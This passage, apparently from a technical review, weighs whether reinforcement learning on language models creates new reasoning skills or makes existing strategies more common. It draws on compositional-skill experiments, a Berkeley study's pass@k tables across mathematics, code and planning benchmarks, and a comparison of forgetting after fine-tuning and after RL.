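Base models do well on most mathematics benchmarks if they get enough attempts, which leaves RL little room to expand what they can solve. Synthetic tasks avoid this problem because researchers can control what a model has learned before RL begins.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied RL using functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter, f(g("abc")) is "ccba". A model may know both functions and still fail to apply one to the result of the other. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL can teach a model a new skill that combines ones it already has.

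Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested models on questions about invented biographies that required combining memorized facts with facts in the prompt. SFT on these questions led to 90% accuracy on familiar facts and reasoning paths, but only 18% on new ones. RL closed much of this gap, but only if the model had first mastered using each kind of fact separately.

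*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* comes closest to the pass@k test, with an experiment on rules for rewriting symbols. The researchers knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining and could check every step it wrote. After RL that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts helped at first, but the gains levelled off.

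These results show how a model can use RL to learn to solve a problem it never solves at first. It can learn to combine two skills on easier problems, where it sometimes succeeds, and then use the same combination on the harder one. It is hard to know how often this happens outside artificial tasks, because nobody has a complete list of the skills a model already has for other tasks. Park, Kaur and Arora also note in *How does RL induce skill composition* that a model may seem to have learned to combine skills when it has only become better at handling longer problems. They separate the two effects in the number game Countdown by tracking success on each shape of arithmetic expression.

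### The Berkeley study of coverage

Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley tried to reconcile these findings in October 2026 by measuring gains and losses in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on 48,000 mathematics problems. A second Qwen run added 5,000 programming problems. Each run lasted 200 steps, and at each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 questions, or about 1.6 million attempts per run.

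They then sampled 1,024 answers to every test problem. These are the pass@1 and pass@1024 scores for Qwen:

| | Base | After RL on mathematics | After RL on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0% → 97.8% | 87.1% → 96.6% | 88.1% → 95.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 90.0% | 33.5% → 83.3% | 44.4% → 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 76.7% | 24.0% → 83.3% | 31.2% → 90.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 63.1% | 25.8% → 63.7% | 31.6% → 60.5% |
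| BoxNet (planning puzzles) | 3.8% → 34.0% | 9.9% → 51.0% | 11.2% → 67.0% |

RL raised Qwen's pass@1 on all five tests. On the three mathematics tests, Qwen's pass@1024 rose on AIME 2025 but fell on the other two, while Gemma's fell on all three.

The AIME results are weaker evidence than they look, because changes this small could easily be chance. On the 2024 exam, RL on mathematics reduced the number of problems solved from 27 to 25, but the base model had solved one of the two lost problems only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. On the 2025 exam, the trained model gained two problems, one of which it solved only once. The same doubt applies to other studies that compare models on 30 AIME problems at large k.

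The results are clearer on BoxNet, in which a model plans how to move colored boxes to their targets. Coverage rose from 34 to 51 of 100 puzzles after RL on mathematics alone. Gemma's rose from 16 to 30, although its pass@1 fell because it became less reliable on the puzzles it could already solve. One puzzle requires the model to deliver three boxes, one of which it must first move to a neighboring square. The original Gemma failed all 1,024 times, while the RL version succeeded 749 times. Cheng and colleagues compare one answer from each version: the original's plan delivers only one box, and the RL version's delivers all three. Both answers used the required format, so better formatting can't explain the difference.

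Some losses were just as large. One programming problem requires the sum of all pairwise differences between up to 100,000 numbers. The Qwen base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the numbers first. After RL on mathematics and code, every attempt ran out of time. On another problem, the same training raised successes from 0 to 74.

### RL as a change in strategy

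The Berkeley team compared the strategies, or "routes", that Qwen used before and after RL on mathematics. For each of 240 questions, they took 16 answers from each version. One language model described the strategy in every answer and grouped similar strategies, without being shown which version had written each answer. A second model checked its work.

After RL, the average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On a programming question about the smallest difference between two sufficiently distant numbers in a list, the base model used three routes, while all 16 of the RL model's answers used the most efficient one, a binary search. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers followed a route absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For example, on a question about finding patterns in text, the base model always compared every pair of matches, but 11 of the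 RL model's 16 answers used binary search.

The base model may already have used those routes occasionally. If it used a route 4% of the time, there was about an even chance that the route would appear in none of its 16 answers. A second batch of 16 base-model answers would also contain some routes missing from the first. The 12.7% is therefore better evidence that RL made rare strategies common than that it produced new ones.

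Cheng and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model with two stages. The model first chooses a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. If there is only one training question, the probability of choosing strategy z on a different question becomes

P_new(z) ∝ P_base(z) × g(z)^c

Here g(z) is the factor by which RL changed the probability of that strategy on the training question, and c measures how similar the model's internal features are for the two questions. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 100%.

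Suppose that before RL, the model tries algebra on 10% of attempts at a new question and brute-force search on 90%. On the training question, RL doubled the probability of algebra and halved that of search. If c is 1, the same factors apply to the new question, so the weight on algebra becomes 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 and the weight on search becomes 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45. The model then uses algebra on 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.45) = 31% of attempts, which makes it more likely to solve the question if algebra is needed and less likely if search is needed.

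RL can widen or narrow coverage, measured here by pass@1024, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. This measure is most sensitive to problems with success rates around one in a thousand. It rises if RL makes the rare strategies that solve those problems more likely and falls if RL makes them less likely, whatever happens to pass@1.

This account explains why Yue's team and the ProRL researchers could both be right about their own tests. But it assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show that RL never adds one. It does show that coverage can increase without any new strategy.

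### Transfer and forgetting

The same account predicts that RL on mathematics will help with some other tasks and hurt with others. Cheng and colleagues tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. After RL on mathematics alone, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. They also fine-tuned both models on 40,000 correct mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B. These are some of the scores, in percent:

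| | Qwen base | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma original | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
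| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

SFT improved Qwen's mathematics far more than RL did, as distillation had in DeepSeek's comparison, but it also harmed performance on other tasks much more. After SFT, Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks and Qwen on ten. The Berkeley team theorizes that RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training questions, while SFT strengthens only those the teacher used. Gemma may have declined more because its teacher was a Qwen-family model, whose reasoning was less similar to Gemma's than to Qwen's.

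Some of this apparent forgetting may come from the test conditions. The fine-tuned models answered with long chains of thought, but several benchmarks, including the one for tool use, limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so the models may have run out of tokens.

RL can also hurt a model's performance on a task for reasons that have little to do with lost knowledge. In one tool-use test, a user asks for facts about axolotls. The Qwen base model makes the correct request to a search tool and stops. The RL version makes the same request, then invents the rest of the exchange and repeats the request, so the test marks it wrong. R1-Zero's lower score on IF-Eval may reflect a similar problem.

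### What solutions to open problems can settle

In 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They can't have copied the solutions from pretraining data, because nobody had written them. This rules out the crudest skeptical view, that language models only repeat reasoning they have seen.

These systems' results don't settle what RL contributed. The developers have published little about how they trained them, and better pretraining, SFT, tools or very large numbers of attempts may also explain their success. A system that solves a problem after thousands of attempts has shown a high pass@k, but its pass@1 may still be low. A fair test would compare each system with its base model, giving both the same tools and number of attempts.

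Even that test might not separate ability from reliability on a long proof. Suppose a proof needs 50 correct steps, and the base model chooses a correct one half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If RL raised the success rate of each step to 98%, a single attempt would succeed 36% of the time. RL would only have made each step more reliable, but no practical number of attempts would have shown that the base model could find the proof. This calculation assumes that the base model sometimes gets each step right. A proof that depends on an idea the base model almost never has would be stronger evidence of a new ability, but outsiders can't identify such an idea without access to that model.

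### Experience and imitation

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself without studying human games, and its success raised hopes that RL could take language models beyond human examples too. Yue and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. There are so many possible texts that a language model starting from scratch would almost never earn a reward, so it needs pretraining. But pretraining also restricts what the model tries, because attempts that depart far from familiar text usually make no sense and earn no reward.

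David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitation of human data was approaching its limits and that future agents would learn mainly from interacting with their environments. R1-Zero is a partial example of such learning, because people supplied the questions and most of the answers, and each attempt ended with a single reward. Yue and colleagues suggest that by acting repeatedly and responding to what happens, agents could gain experience that this kind of training can't provide.

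In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models learn to mimic people rather than to achieve goals, and he denied that imitation gives them a good starting point for learning from experience. The experiments on base models are evidence against his second claim, at least in mathematics. Llama improved much more from RL after extra pretraining on suitable text, so imitation helped it learn from its own attempts. But none of these experiments tested Sutton's preferred alternative, an agent that learns from experience from the beginning.

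Others hold that RL mostly brings out abilities the model already learned by imitation. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes a strict form of this view, arguing that without outside help to explore, ordinary RL can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this view with the finding that RL changed models' final output but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. The success of distillation and Qwen's gains from random rewards also fit this view. The symbol-rewriting experiment is harder to reconcile with it, because RL there built combinations that the pretrained model almost never produced.

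The disagreement affects how developers should use additional compute. If RL only draws out existing abilities, it will eventually stop improving the model unless developers also improve pretraining or train the model to imitate a stronger one. If RL can combine skills into new ones, developers have more reason to build training tasks that require unfamiliar combinations, starting with versions easy enough for the model to solve occasionally.
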